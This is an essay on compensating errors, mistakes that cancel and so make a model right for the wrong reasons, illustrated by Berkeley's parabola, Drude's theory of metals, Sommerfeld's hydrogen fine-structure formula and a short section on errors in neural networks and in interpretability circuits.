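# Compensating errors in scientific models and neural networks: when success can be credited to the theory, and how to detect them

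## What compensating errors are, and why they matter for trusting a model

Compensating errors are two or more mistakes in a model whose effects on a prediction cancel, though each would spoil the prediction on its own. A model with such errors can give the right answer, and that answer alone doesn't reveal them. In *The Analyst* (1734), the philosopher George Berkeley charged that users of Newton and Leibniz's calculus arrived at truth "by virtue of a twofold mistake".

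### Berkeley's parabola

Berkeley accepted the theorems of the calculus but attacked the reasoning behind them. Mathematicians of his day worked with infinitesimals, quantities supposedly smaller than any finite number and yet not zero. They divided by these quantities in one step of a proof and discarded them in the next. Berkeley argued that the method's correct results did not prove its principles sound, because a person can reason from false premises to a true conclusion. He still had to explain how a faulty method could succeed so often, and he began with the problem of drawing a tangent to a parabola.

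The problem is to find the subtangent of the parabola y² = px, where p is a fixed number, at a point a distance x along the axis and a height y above it. The tangent at that point, extended backwards, meets the axis, and the subtangent is the distance along the axis from there to the spot directly below the point. The Greek geometer Apollonius had already proved that it equals 2x.

The calculus method starts with a small step dx along the axis, over which the curve rises by dy. If that little piece of curve were a straight piece of the tangent, the small triangle with sides dx and dy would have the same shape as the large triangle formed by the subtangent and y, and so

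subtangent = y·dx / dy.

But the parabola curves below its tangent. Over the step dx the tangent rises by dy + z, where z is the gap between the tangent and the curve, so the correct expression is y·dx / (dy + z). Treating the curve as the tangent makes the divisor too small by z.

The value of dy introduces another error. The standard rule gives 2y·dy = p·dx, so dy = p·dx/2y. But expanding (y + dy)² = p(x + dx) in full gives 2y·dy + dy² = p·dx, so dy = p·dx/2y − dy²/2y. Dropping the square therefore makes dy too large by dy²/2y. Berkeley used Apollonius's theorem to show that z equals dy²/2y exactly. The divisor is therefore too small by z and too large by the same length, so the two errors cancel and the subtangent correctly comes out as y·dx ÷ (p·dx/2y) = 2y²/p = 2x.

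Berkeley insisted that the step could just as well be "a Foot or a Yard long", so we can check the result with ordinary numbers. Suppose p = 1 and the step runs from the point x = 4, y = 2 to the point x = 9, y = 3. Then dx = 5, dy = 1 and z = 1/4, and the true subtangent is 8. Mistaking the curve for the tangent but using the true rise gives 2 × 5 / 1 = 10. Accounting for the gap but dropping the square gives 2 × 5 / 1.5, or about 6.7. Making both mistakes gives 2 × 5 / 1.25 = 8.

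Berkeley's account falls short as an explanation of the calculus in general. The editor of a modern edition, in the *Editor's Introduction* and the notes to the text, accepts his argument for the parabola but finds no argument that errors cancel in every use of the calculus, and points to unwarranted assumptions in his later examples. Kirsti Andersen (2011), in *One of Berkeley's arguments on compensating errors in the calculus*, finds him unclear about whether the steps dx and dy are finite or infinitesimal. A hostile web page titled *George Berkeley* objects that his argument is circular, because the proof that the errors match relies on Apollonius's theorem, which already contains the answer. This objection seems fair, and the difficulty extends well beyond geometry. Berkeley could show that the errors cancelled because he knew the true subtangent from an independent source, but a scientist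 with a new model usually has no independent answer to check it against.

### When errors cancel

Suppose a prediction f depends on two quantities, a and b, and a model has each of them slightly wrong, by δa and δb. For small errors the total error in the prediction is approximately

error in f ≈ (∂f/∂a)·δa + (∂f/∂b)·δb.

The symbol ∂f/∂a stands for the sensitivity of f to a, that is, how much f changes per unit change in a while b stays fixed. Each error counts in proportion to the prediction's sensitivity to it. If both errors affect the prediction, the total vanishes only under a special condition:

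δa/δb = −(∂f/∂b) / (∂f/∂a).

Two errors, δa and δb, cancel only when they are in one particular ratio. If δa is plotted against δb, the pairs that cancel form a single straight line through the origin, and there is no reason to expect errors that arise independently to fall on it.

Errors in a and b that cancel in one situation may not cancel in another, because both the errors and the sensitivities can change. A pair that cancels at room temperature, for example, may not cancel at a thousand degrees. If the same model also predicts a quantity g, errors that cancel in f will generally show up in g, unless g's sensitivities to a and b are in the same proportion as f's. For this reason, a model that gets one quantity right and a closely related one badly wrong ought to make its users suspicious.

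The formula covers small errors, but large ones can also cancel. The simplest case is a product in which one factor is a hundred times too small and another is a hundred times too large, which leaves the result unchanged. In *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, Pizzochero (2025) finds nearly this pair of errors in Paul Drude's 1900 theory of metals.

Errors can cancel by luck, but tuning can also make them cancel. Modellers often tune a model by adjusting its uncertain parameters until its output matches chosen observations. If b is wrong and the modeller adjusts a until f comes out right, the two errors will lie on the cancelling line, and a may be further from its true value than before. Training a neural network raises the same worry, since it also adjusts internal numbers until the outputs improve.

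Mistakes in a model are often omissions rather than wrong values. An omitted effect is something that influences the quantity predicted and that the model leaves out. Let the truth be

y = 10 + 3x − x²,

and let a model omit both of the terms in x, so that it predicts y = 10 everywhere.

| x | Omitted 3x | Omitted −x² | True y | Model's y | Model minus truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
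| 1.5 | 4.5 | −2.25 | 12.25 | 10 | −2.25 |
| 3 | 9 | −9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | −16 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 18 | −36 | −8 | 10 | 18 |

The model is exact at x = 3, although it leaves out two effects that are each nearly as large as the prediction. At x = 6 it is wrong by 18 and has the wrong sign. A tester who sampled only between 0 and 3 would never see an error above 2.25 and might reasonably report a decent approximation with a little scatter. The scatter is the only clue in those data. The model's answer is too low just below x = 3 and too high just above it, as expected where two effects of different shape cross.

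### Right answers with other causes

Many models leave things out without becoming less accurate. In the top row of the table, where x = 0, the model is exact because both omitted terms are zero. The predictions alone don't distinguish this success from the one at x = 3, but restoring an omitted term does. With 3x back in the model, the prediction at x = 0 stays at 10, while the prediction at x = 3 rises to 19. The distinction matters in historical disputes, because people who agree that a theory left something out can still disagree about whether the omission had any effect. One such dispute concerns Arnold Sommerfeld's 1916 formula for the spectrum of hydrogen.

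An idealization, or deliberate simplification, may also introduce a real but small error. The school formula for a pendulum's period ignores the width of the swing. The period it gives is about 0.2 per cent too short for a swing of 10 degrees to either side, and about 7 per cent too short at 60 degrees. No second mistake offsets this error. A physicist can calculate in advance how it grows, and including the neglected effect improves the prediction at every width, whereas correcting only one of two compensating errors can make a prediction worse.

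Random errors also cancel, but they do so through averaging. A surveyor who measures a wall a hundred times, with independent, unbiased errors of about a millimetre, can expect the average to be off by about a tenth of a millimetre. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so the surveyor can predict how well the errors will cancel and can improve the result by measuring more. Compensating errors are systematic, so they recur every time anyone runs the model under the same conditions. In the example above, a thousand runs at x = 3 would all give the exact answer, and none would reveal the error at x = 6.

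Sometimes a known constraint guarantees that errors cancel. Suppose a clerk draws the boundary between two districts along the wrong street. Every resident still falls in one district or the other, so one district gains exactly the residents the other loses, and the town's total is right wherever the clerk draws the line. Berkeley's parabola has a similar guarantee. The gap z and the dropped quantity dy²/2y are equal at every point of the curve and for every step size, so using the method on a parabola never exposed its errors. The reasoning still contains two errors, but the geometry explains why they always cancel. Compensating errors are dangerous in science when there is no such guarantee, or when scientists don't know where it stops applying.

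### Credit and detection

Berkeley saw that a correct conclusion drawn from inaccurate premises must be correct for some other reason, perhaps because of principles that the person who drew it "never knew or thought of". In modern terms, he was asking whether a theory deserves credit for a success. It does when its claims about the underlying process explain why the prediction came out right. The model y = 10 deserves some credit at x = 0, where the true value consists only of the constant 10. At x = 3, its implicit claim that x has no influence deserves no credit, since the answer is right only because 9 and −9 cancel.

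Every case of compensating errors raises this question about credit and a more practical one about whether anyone could have detected the cancellation before it broke down. Answering the first question may not answer the second. A historian with a better theory may establish decades later that an old success was a fluke, but that doesn't help the people who had to decide at the time whether to rely on the model.

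Philosophers care whether a success can be credited to the theory because of the no-miracles argument, which J. J. C. Smart and Hilary Putnam made famous. According to this argument, the success of science would be an incredible coincidence if its theories were not at least roughly true. Compensating errors can produce such a coincidence, and Pizzochero points out that it is neither miraculous nor inexplicable, since one can state exactly which errors offset which.

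Selective realism is a more cautious view. Its defenders believe only the parts of a theory that its successful predictions depend on. Compensating errors are awkward for this view because a prediction that rests on two offsetting mistakes depends on both, so the mistakes seem to meet the view's standard for belief.

The most direct way to detect compensating errors is to correct one suspected error, leave the other in place and run the model again. If the prediction gets worse, the success depended on cancellation. Berkeley's parabola gave 10 or 6.7 instead of 8 when only one of the mistakes was present. In the model y = 10, restoring only 3x changes the correct answer of 10 at x = 3 to 19, and restoring only −x² changes it to 1.

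The test requires a trustworthy correction for at least one of the errors, and often nobody has one until a better theory exists. Its result also depends on where the tester applies it. At x = 6, the two omissions only partly offset each other. Restoring 3x alone doubles the model's error from 18 to 36, while restoring −x² alone gives −26, which is wrong by 18 in the other direction. A tester who tried only the second correction would learn little. When the errors are more unequal, correcting the larger one improves the prediction, even though the errors were partly cancelling. It is therefore worth correcting each suspected error in turn.

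Compensating errors can make a model harder to improve. If a scientist makes a well-motivated correction to one error without suspecting the second, the prediction gets worse, and the scientist may well conclude that the correction was wrong. The errors that produce a good fit can therefore go uncorrected.

### Errors in a network and errors in its explanation

All of this also applies to neural networks, but nobody writes down the theory inside a network. Developers design a training process that sets millions or billions of numerical parameters, and mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards how the resulting network operates. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's reverse-engineering branch as breaking a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. Both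 the network and the researcher's account of it can therefore be right for the wrong reason.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. It does this in a series of layers. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and neurons, simple units that respond to patterns in the information at a single position. Heads and neurons are examples of components, parts whose contribution to the output researchers can measure. Sharkey and colleagues note that a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things.

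At each position the network keeps a running sum, a long list of numbers. Components read from this sum and add their own outputs to it. After the last layer the network converts the sum into logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens before it turns scores into probabilities. Apart from a rescaling step just before the end, this means that the logit of any token is a total of separate contributions, one from each component:

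logit ≈ starting value + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

Some of the contributions are positive and some negative, so much of their effect could cancel out. A negative contribution is not necessarily a mistake. For example, a component that lowers the score of the right answer may keep the network from being too confident.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that a researcher proposes to explain one behaviour. Researchers test circuits by intervening on the network. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, or replace it with an average or a value from another input, and see what changes. In activation patching, they copy a component's activity from one input into the run on another. Suppose a network is completing "The capital of France is". If copying in an attention head's activity from the run on "The capital of Italy is" raises the logit of "Rome", that head plays a causal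 role in selecting the city. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the whole network's behaviour.

Imagine a network that adds numbers. One attention head contributes an estimate of the total that is ten too high, and a group of neurons lowers the estimate by ten, but only when the inputs are two-digit numbers, as they were in all the training examples. The network is always right on two-digit numbers. On three-digit numbers, the neurons don't fire and the answers are ten too high. A change in the kind of inputs a model receives, compared with those it was built or tested on, is called a distribution shift. It has the same effect on this network as moving from x = 3 to x = 6 had on the model y = 10. Ablating the neurons while the network was adding two-digit numbers would have exposed the problem earlier.

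Errors can also cancel in an explanation of a network that itself works well. Suppose the network gives the right answer a logit of 12, and a researcher finds a circuit of five heads that, run without the rest, also gives it 12. The two match only because the researcher has left out two components that contribute 3 and −3, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems that the five heads are the full explanation. On a different set of inputs, the same two components contribute 3 and 2, and the circuit falls 5 short of the network. The network was right both times, but the researcher's account of it failed, along with any forecast or safety claim based on that account. The one-sided correction here is to put one of the omitted components back into the circuit, which on the original inputs then gives 15 or 9 instead of the network's 12.

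Sharkey and colleagues say we understand a network when knowing its mechanisms lets us predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it. If an explanation leaves out mechanisms whose effects cancel on the tested inputs, it can match every output on those inputs and still fail the predictive part of this standard, because the effects may not cancel on other inputs.

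## Drude's theory of metals and the Wiedemann-Franz law

Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz found that, at a given temperature, the ratio of the two conductivities is nearly the same from one metal to the next. About twenty years later Ludvig Lorenz showed that the ratio rises in proportion to the absolute temperature. If κ is the thermal conductivity, σ the electrical conductivity and T the temperature, the Wiedemann-Franz law is

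κ / (σT) = L,

where L, the Lorenz number, is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K² (watt-ohms per kelvin squared). In the measurements at 273 K that Pizzochero collects, L runs from 2.12 × 10⁻⁸ for sodium to 2.90 × 10⁻⁸ for niobium. Heating beryllium by a hundred degrees changes its value only from 2.36 to 2.42 × 10⁻⁸.

Paul Drude explained the law in 1900, three years after J. J. Thomson discovered the electron. He treated the electrons in a metal as a gas whose particles exert no forces on one another and change course only when they strike the metal's ions, the heavy charged atoms that stay in place. From this picture he derived the law and a value for L close to the measured one. *Einstein and the Early Theory of Superconductivity, 1919-1922* describes the derivation as the electron theory's most impressive success, and Pizzochero quotes a textbook's statement that physicists long took it as proof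 of Drude's classical picture. Drude had not used measured conductivities to build the theory, so tuning can't explain the agreement.

### One formula, two theories

An electric field E accelerates an electron of charge e and mass m for an average time τ before a collision randomizes its direction. The electron therefore drifts at an average speed of eEτ/m. With n electrons per unit volume, the current per unit area is ne times this speed, and so

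σ = ne²τ / m.

For the heat flow, picture a plane across a metal bar that is hotter on the left. An electron crossing from the left had its last collision a distance of about vτ back, where v is its speed, and it carries the energy typical of that hotter place. An electron crossing from the right carries less. The net flow of heat depends on the speed twice over, because faster electrons cross the plane more often and also come from further away, where the temperature differs more. It also depends on the electrons' heat capacity c, the energy needed to warm the electrons in a unit volume by one degree. In three dimensions the result is

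κ = v²τc / 3.

Dividing one conductivity by the other removes τ, which Drude could not calculate from first principles:

L = κ / (σT) = mv²c / (3ne²T).

The prediction now depends on v² and c. In a classical gas the average kinetic energy of a particle, ½mv², equals (3/2)k_BT, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Hence mv² = 3k_BT. Each degree of warming adds (3/2)k_B of energy per electron, so c = (3/2)nk_B. Putting both into the formula gives

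L = (3/2)(k_B/e)² ≈ 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K²,

a little under half the measured value.

In 1928 Arnold Sommerfeld repeated the calculation with quantum mechanics. At most two electrons can occupy each energy state he considered, so electrons fill the states from the lowest energy upwards. The most energetic ones have the Fermi energy, ε_F, which is between 1 and 10 electronvolts in typical metals. The thermal energy k_BT is only about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. Only electrons near the Fermi energy can absorb so little energy, because all the states within reach of the others are already occupied.

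The speed that matters is therefore the speed at the top, where mv² = 2ε_F. The heat capacity is small, because only a fraction of the electrons, of order k_BT/ε_F, contribute to it:

c = (π²/2)(k_BT/ε_F)nk_B.

With these two values the same formula gives

L = (π²/3)(k_B/e)² ≈ 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K²,

in excellent agreement with experiment.

### The size of the two errors

If Sommerfeld's values are right, Drude's v² is too small by a factor of 2ε_F/(3k_BT), and his heat capacity is too large by a factor of 3ε_F/(π²k_BT). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the factor by which his Lorenz number falls short:

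[2ε_F/(3k_BT)] ÷ [3ε_F/(π²k_BT)] = 2π²/9 ≈ 2.19.

The ratio of the Fermi energy to the thermal energy has dropped out. In a metal with a Fermi energy of 5 electronvolts at 300 K, v² is too small by a factor of 129 and the heat capacity too large by a factor of 59. Textbooks round both to 100. Other metals and other temperatures give other pairs of factors, but the shortfall is always 2.19, provided that the thermal energy is far below the Fermi energy. (Pizzochero's closing remarks swap the errors, with the velocity overestimated and the heat capacity underestimated. His derivation has them the right way round.)

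Pizzochero carries out the one-sided correction by putting Sommerfeld's values into Drude's theory one at a time. For the 5-electronvolt metal at 300 K the results are:

| Speed | Heat capacity | L, in 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K² |
|---|---|---|
| Drude's | Drude's | 1.11 |
| Sommerfeld's | Drude's | 144 |
| Drude's | Sommerfeld's | 0.019 |
| Sommerfeld's | Sommerfeld's | 2.44 |

Making only one of the two corrections makes the prediction wrong by about two orders of magnitude, and the law no longer holds. If only the speed is corrected, L equals k_Bε_F/(e²T), which falls as the metal warms and could differ tenfold between metals. If only the heat capacity is corrected, L rises in proportion to the temperature.

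Drude also made a smaller error that happened to improve his result. His assumptions give 1.11 × 10⁻⁸, but he published about 2.23 × 10⁻⁸, which is within a tenth of the measured value. *Drude's lesser known error of a factor of two and Lorentz's correction* (Singh, 2024) traces the error to Drude's treatment of the time between collisions. Drude reasoned that, at a random moment, an electron has on average been accelerating for only half that time, which halved his electrical conductivity. For the thermal conductivity, he took a formula from the theory of gases and used the full time. The ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity therefore came out twice as large as his assumptions justified.

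In 1905 Hendrik Lorentz used a single collision time for both conductivities, and the predicted value fell to 1.11 × 10⁻⁸. The correction was sound, but it made the theory's best result worse because Drude's slip had offset nearly all of the remaining shortfall, a factor of 2.19. Pizzochero mentions the slip in a footnote and says that it has "no scientific or philosophical significance". That seems too quick, since his own argument relies on imagined corrections of this kind, and Lorentz actually made one.

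### Pizzochero's lessons

Pizzochero draws three lessons from the case. Coincidence can be a legitimate explanation of a theory's success. Making a false theory truer does not necessarily make it more successful. And antirealists, who deny that success is good evidence of truth, can combine several explanations of the same success.

The two half-corrected theories in the table show that correcting a theory piece by piece can make it less accurate. They don't establish the stronger claim that a truer theory can be less successful. The electrons' speed and heat capacity both follow from how energy is distributed among them, and no single distribution gives Sommerfeld's speed together with Drude's heat capacity. A physicist who accepted the quantum distribution would therefore have changed both values at once and gone straight from 1.11 to 2.44. The weaker claim still matters in practice, because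 researchers often have only one piece to correct, as Lorentz did.

As an example of combining explanations, Pizzochero uses Kyle Stanford's proposal that a false theory succeeds when its predictions are close to those of the true one. Coincidence then explains why Drude's predictions are close to Sommerfeld's. The two ideas are compatible, but coincidence is the larger part of the explanation in this case.

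The success may not have been entirely a coincidence. Drude's two errors cancel to within a factor of 2.19 in every ordinary metal, which suggests that they are not independent. A lecturer's blog post, *teaching students to be more critical* (2015), presents the case as a right answer for the wrong reasons, but also points out that Drude's and Sommerfeld's theories use the same expression for thermal conductivity. In Drude's theory the heat capacity is constant and v² grows with temperature, while in Sommerfeld's it is the other way round, so the product of the two is proportional to temperature in both theories.

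*Drude vs Reality* (2002), a note for a physics course at the University of Chicago, traces both errors to the electrons' kinetic energy, which is much larger than in Drude's theory and much less sensitive to temperature. The size of this energy determines v², and its sensitivity to temperature determines the heat capacity.

The note gives no argument that the errors had to offset each other, and Pizzochero knows of no explanation in the physics literature except coincidence. But Sommerfeld's theory seems to supply one. Suppose the Fermi energy doubles while the number of electrons stays the same. Then v² at the Fermi energy doubles. The electrons are also spread over twice the range of energies, so half as many are close enough to the Fermi energy to take up heat. The product of v² and the number of electrons that can take up heat is therefore unchanged. Each of these electrons carries a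 charge e and heat of order k_BT, and the same collisions hinder the flow of both. L must then be (k_B/e)² times a number of order one, which is 3/2 if the electrons form a classical gas and π²/3 if they form a quantum one.

Pizzochero considers a similar reading and doubts that it will work, though he doesn't rule it out. He objects that Drude's equations do not carry over intact to Sommerfeld's theory and that the temperature dependences are reversed. The equations for v² and c do not carry over, but the formula that combines them does, and Pizzochero himself obtains the quantum value by putting Sommerfeld's quantities into it. The reversed temperature dependences cancel in that formula for the same reason the Fermi energy does.

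On this reading, Drude's theory deserves credit for part of its success. Drude was right that the same electrons carry charge and heat and that the same collisions limit both, although the electrons really collide with impurities and vibrations of the metal rather than with stationary ions. The shared electrons and collisions are enough to explain why L is nearly the same for all metals and of order (k_B/e)². Drude's account of how fast the electrons move and how much heat they hold deserves no credit. The numerical factor was partly luck, since the argument gives no reason for 3/2 and π²/3 to be so close. If collisions hindered heat and charge to different degrees, τ would not cancel, and Drude's and Sommerfeld's predictions would both fail.

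A realist could also concede that Drude's whole success was a fluke but reply that one fluke does not refute a general rule, just as one student's cheating does not show that high marks usually have nothing to do with understanding. Pizzochero answers that this makes realism too vague to be informative, and that realists usually defend their view case by case. He thinks a structural explanation is more likely to work for Sommerfeld's 1916 formula for the hydrogen spectrum than for Drude's success. The argument from the shared formula makes the difference between the two cases smaller, because it supports a structural explanation of Drude's success too.

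### Quantities that depend on only one error

Nobody in 1900 could have used Sommerfeld's values to correct only one of the two errors. But other measurable quantities depend on the heat capacity and not on v², so in those quantities the error in v² can't offset the error in the heat capacity.

The heat capacity itself is the most direct check. At room temperature a mole of most simple solids absorbs about 25 joules for each degree of warming, a rule that Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit found early in the nineteenth century. Atomic vibrations account for all of it. If every atom also released one electron into a classical gas, a metal would absorb a further 12.5 joules, half as much again. Metals show no such excess. *Electronic Contributions to Thermal Properties*, a chapter of solid-state physics notes, calls this the first major thermal failure of Drude's model. Max Reinganum raised the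 difficulty soon after Drude's paper appeared.

The failure is clearer at low temperatures, where the atoms' contribution to the heat capacity falls as the cube of the temperature and the electrons' contribution falls only in proportion to it, so physicists can separate the two. In potassium, the electrons contribute 2.08T millijoules per mole per kelvin, where T is the temperature in kelvins, or 0.0083 joules per mole per kelvin at 4 K. Drude's theory still predicts 12.5 joules per mole per kelvin, about 1,500 times too much.

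A defender of Drude could reply that only a few of a metal's electrons are free to move. Fewer free electrons would mean a smaller heat capacity, and because the classical value of L does not depend on n, the successful prediction would not change. By 1911 physicists broadly agreed that either the predicted heat capacity was wrong or the electrons' contribution was negligible.

The thermopower closes this way out. When one end of a bar is hotter than the other, electrons drift towards the cold end until an electric field builds up and stops them. The thermopower Q is the strength of that field per unit of temperature gradient. Toffoli (2026), in *The Drude Theory of Metals*, a set of university lecture slides, derives it by setting the drift caused by the temperature difference against the drift caused by the field. The collision time drops out again, and the result is

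Q = −c / (3ne).

The thermopower Q depends on the heat capacity only through c/n, the heat capacity per electron. In a classical gas, c/n is (3/2)k_B regardless of the number of free electrons, so Drude's theory gives Q = −k_B/(2e), or −43 microvolts per kelvin, for every metal. Measured values are on the order of a microvolt per kelvin. Toffoli attributes the gap to the uncompensated error in the heat capacity. Using Sommerfeld's heat capacity for the metal with a Fermi energy of 5 electronvolts in the same formula gives −0.7 microvolts per kelvin at 300 K, which is about the right size.

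The error in the speed was much harder to detect. Multiplying Drude's speed by the collision time inferred from measured conductivities gives the distance an electron travels between collisions. Toffoli puts it at 1 to 10 ångströms, about the spacing between atoms, as expected if electrons bounced from ion to ion. The actual speed is about ten times greater, and in a very cold metal with few defects an electron can travel for centimetres. No second error offset the error in the speed here, so the calculated distance was wrong, but it made the false picture look more plausible because it matched the atomic spacing.

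A physicist who trusted the formula for L could in principle have calculated v² from the measured Lorenz number and the electrons' measured heat capacity. The result would have been about a hundred times the classical value at room temperature. But accepting it meant trusting a formula derived from a classical gas while rejecting the classical speeds of the gas particles, and physicists had no theory to justify doing both until Enrico Fermi and Paul Dirac worked out the quantum statistics of electrons in 1926.

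## Sommerfeld's formula for the hydrogen spectrum

Hot hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, which a spectroscope shows as separate lines. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found that some of these lines are groups of lines very close together, a splitting called fine structure. Arnold Sommerfeld, whose later theory of metals corrected Drude's, derived a formula for it in 1916. Paul Dirac's relativistic quantum theory gave exactly the same formula in 1928, although Sommerfeld had left out the wave behaviour of electrons and their spin, both of which Dirac's theory includes. By comparison, Drude's two errors left his result off by a factor of 2.19. Physicists and philosophers disagree about whether Sommerfeld's omissions cancelled or made no difference.

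### Orbits that do not quite close

Sommerfeld started from Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which the electron circles the nucleus but can occupy only certain orbits. A whole number n, called a quantum number, labels each orbit, and the energy of the nth orbit is −E₁/n², where E₁ is 13.6 electronvolts. When the electron drops to a lower orbit, the atom emits light whose frequency is the difference in energy divided by Planck's constant h. Bohr's model has only one energy for each n, so it predicts single lines where a good spectroscope shows several.

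Sommerfeld allowed ellipses as well as circles, and selected the permitted ones with two conditions:

L = kħ and I_r = n_rħ.

Here ħ is h/2π, L is the electron's angular momentum around the nucleus, and I_r, which is zero for a circular orbit, measures its motion towards and away from the nucleus. The whole numbers k and n_r add up to Bohr's n. Sommerfeld excluded k = 0 because an electron with no angular momentum would run into the nucleus. For n = 2, this leaves a circle (k = 2) and an ellipse twice as long as it is wide (k = 1).

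In Newtonian mechanics the energy depends only on the length of the ellipse, so these two orbits have the same energy and there is no fine structure. Sommerfeld then applied special relativity. An electron on the ellipse moves faster when it is near the nucleus, and its mass increases with its speed. As a result the path doesn't close, and the long axis of the ellipse slowly turns, so that the electron traces a rosette. The energy now depends slightly on k:

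E = −(E₁/n²) · [1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)],

apart from much smaller terms. The fine-structure constant α is about 1/137. For n = 2, the quantity n/k − 3/4 is 5/4 for the ellipse and 1/4 for the circle. The ellipse therefore has the lower energy, by α²E₁/16. This is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts, or about one part in 75,000 of the energy of the level.

Dirac's theory describes the electron as a wave instead of a particle in orbit. It also gives the electron spin, a built-in angular momentum that can point in only two ways along any chosen axis. Physicists now usually explain fine structure by the interaction between this spin and the electron's motion around the nucleus. Yet when Charles Darwin and Walter Gordon solved Dirac's equation for hydrogen in 1928, they found Sommerfeld's formula with j + 1/2 in place of k. The number j gives the electron's total angular momentum, including spin, and takes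 the values 1/2, 3/2 and so on. For each n, j + 1/2 therefore takes the same whole-number values as k, so the energies are identical.

Pizzochero collects physicists' reactions to the agreement. Werner Heisenberg called it a miracle, Steven Weinberg called it an accident, and Ralph Kronig thought it was perhaps "the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics".

### Two missing halves

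Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam gave the best-known explanation in their book *Variational Principles in Dynamics and Quantum Theory*. They wrote that Sommerfeld succeeded because his neglect of wave mechanics and his neglect of spin "by chance cancel each other in the case of the hydrogen atom". Others shared this view, but nobody had derived it in detail from Dirac's equation until Keppeler, in *Torus quantization for spinning particles* (2002), worked out how each omission changes Sommerfeld's two conditions.

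Keppeler used a semiclassical method, which keeps the classical orbits but requires a wave that travels along them to match itself when it returns to its starting point. The wave loses a quarter of a cycle at each turning point. The in-and-out motion has two turning points, the nearest and the farthest from the nucleus, so the wave loses half a cycle on each round trip, and the condition for n_r needs an extra 1/2 to compensate. The angular motion also has two turning points, so its condition needs the same correction.

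Spin adds a second correction. As the electron moves, its spin axis rotates. Keppeler found that for both conditions the relevant rotation over a cycle is exactly one full turn. The wave of an electron changes sign when the spin makes one full turn, which is another half-cycle shift, forwards or backwards depending on which way the spin points. The corrected conditions are

L = ħ(l + 1/2 ± 1/2) and I_r = ħ(n_r + 1/2 ± 1/2),

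with the same sign in both. The letter l stands for the whole number that Sommerfeld called k. With the minus sign the two halves cancel, and with the plus sign they add up to one. In both cases the result is a whole number, and L and I_r take exactly the values that Sommerfeld gave them.

The corrections do change the number of states at each energy. *Semiclassical quantisation rules for the Dirac and Pauli equations*, Keppeler's longer account of this work, gives the example of hydrogen's lowest level, where L = ħ and I_r = 0. Sommerfeld could reach these values in only one way, with k = 1 and n_r = 0. The corrected conditions allow two ways, l = 1 and n_r = 0 with the minus sign, or l = 0 and n_r = −1 with the plus sign. Dirac's theory also has two states at this level, one for each direction of the spin. Sommerfeld therefore had the right energies but the wrong number of states.

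Keppeler calls the cancellation a "freak of nature", which fits the radial condition but not the angular one. In the angular condition, symmetry guarantees that the spin makes a full turn whenever the force depends only on distance from the centre. In the radial condition, the full turn is special to hydrogen's inverse-square attraction. The net rotation there is the angle the electron sweeps out during one in-and-out trip minus the angle its spin axis turns. Because the orbit is a rosette, the electron sweeps out slightly more than a full turn. Keppeler's integrals imply that the spin axis turns by exactly this excess, so the difference is one full turn for every orbit.

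Other forces do not produce this match. Keppeler also analyzes a particle that is held by a spring-like force and whose spin interacts with its orbital motion. There the wave corrections raise every energy by the same fixed amount, while the spin correction depends on the strength of the interaction and on the angular momentum. So the two do not cancel in general, and Sommerfeld's whole-number conditions would give the wrong energies.

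Semiclassical methods usually give only approximate answers, so Sommerfeld's exact agreement with Dirac needs further explanation. Suslov (2024), in *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions*, proves that for a family of problems that includes hydrogen, the semiclassical method and the full wave equation give the same equation for the energies. Suslov calls this a mathematical coincidence. The result explains why a semiclassical treatment of Dirac's equation is exact, but not why Sommerfeld could leave out both halves.

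### Restoring only one of the omissions

The one-sided correction is possible here because physicists have a relativistic wave equation for particles without spin, the Klein-Gordon equation, which they use for charged pions. Applied to hydrogen, it treats the electron as a wave but leaves out its spin. The resulting energies have the same form as Sommerfeld's, except that l + 1/2 replaces k, with l running from 0 to n − 1.

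For n = 2, Sommerfeld's splitting comes from the difference

(2/1 − 3/4) − (2/2 − 3/4) = 5/4 − 1/4 = 1,

in units of α²E₁/16. The Klein-Gordon equation gives

(2/(1/2) − 3/4) − (2/(3/2) − 3/4) = 13/4 − 7/12 = 8/3.

Adding wave mechanics without spin therefore makes the splitting at n = 2 too large by a factor of 8/3. *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025) gives the same factor and notes that experiment agrees with Sommerfeld. Suslov's general expression for the factor is 4n/(2n − 1), which falls towards 2 for large n, so the spinless theory is wrong by at least a factor of two at every level that has fine structure.

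Including spin as well restores Sommerfeld's energies. The table gives the fine-structure term, n/k − 3/4 or its counterpart, for each n = 2 state in Dirac's theory. A larger value means a lower energy.

| State in Dirac's theory | Sommerfeld | Wave mechanics, no spin | Wave mechanics and spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| l = 0, j = 1/2 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| l = 1, j = 1/2 | no separate state | 0.58 | 1.25 |
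| l = 1, j = 3/2 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

Wave mechanics alone changes the first number by 2 and the last by 1/3, and spin reverses both changes. The middle state has no counterpart of its own in Sommerfeld's theory. Its energy coincides with that of the first state, so it adds no new level. (In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford measured a very small gap between these two states, which Dirac's formula also misses.)

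Correcting only for spin produces the same wrong spectrum as correcting only for wave mechanics. Keppeler's conditions with the ±1/2 for spin but without the 1/2 for wave mechanics again give L and I_r half-integer values, and the energies are those of the Klein-Gordon equation.

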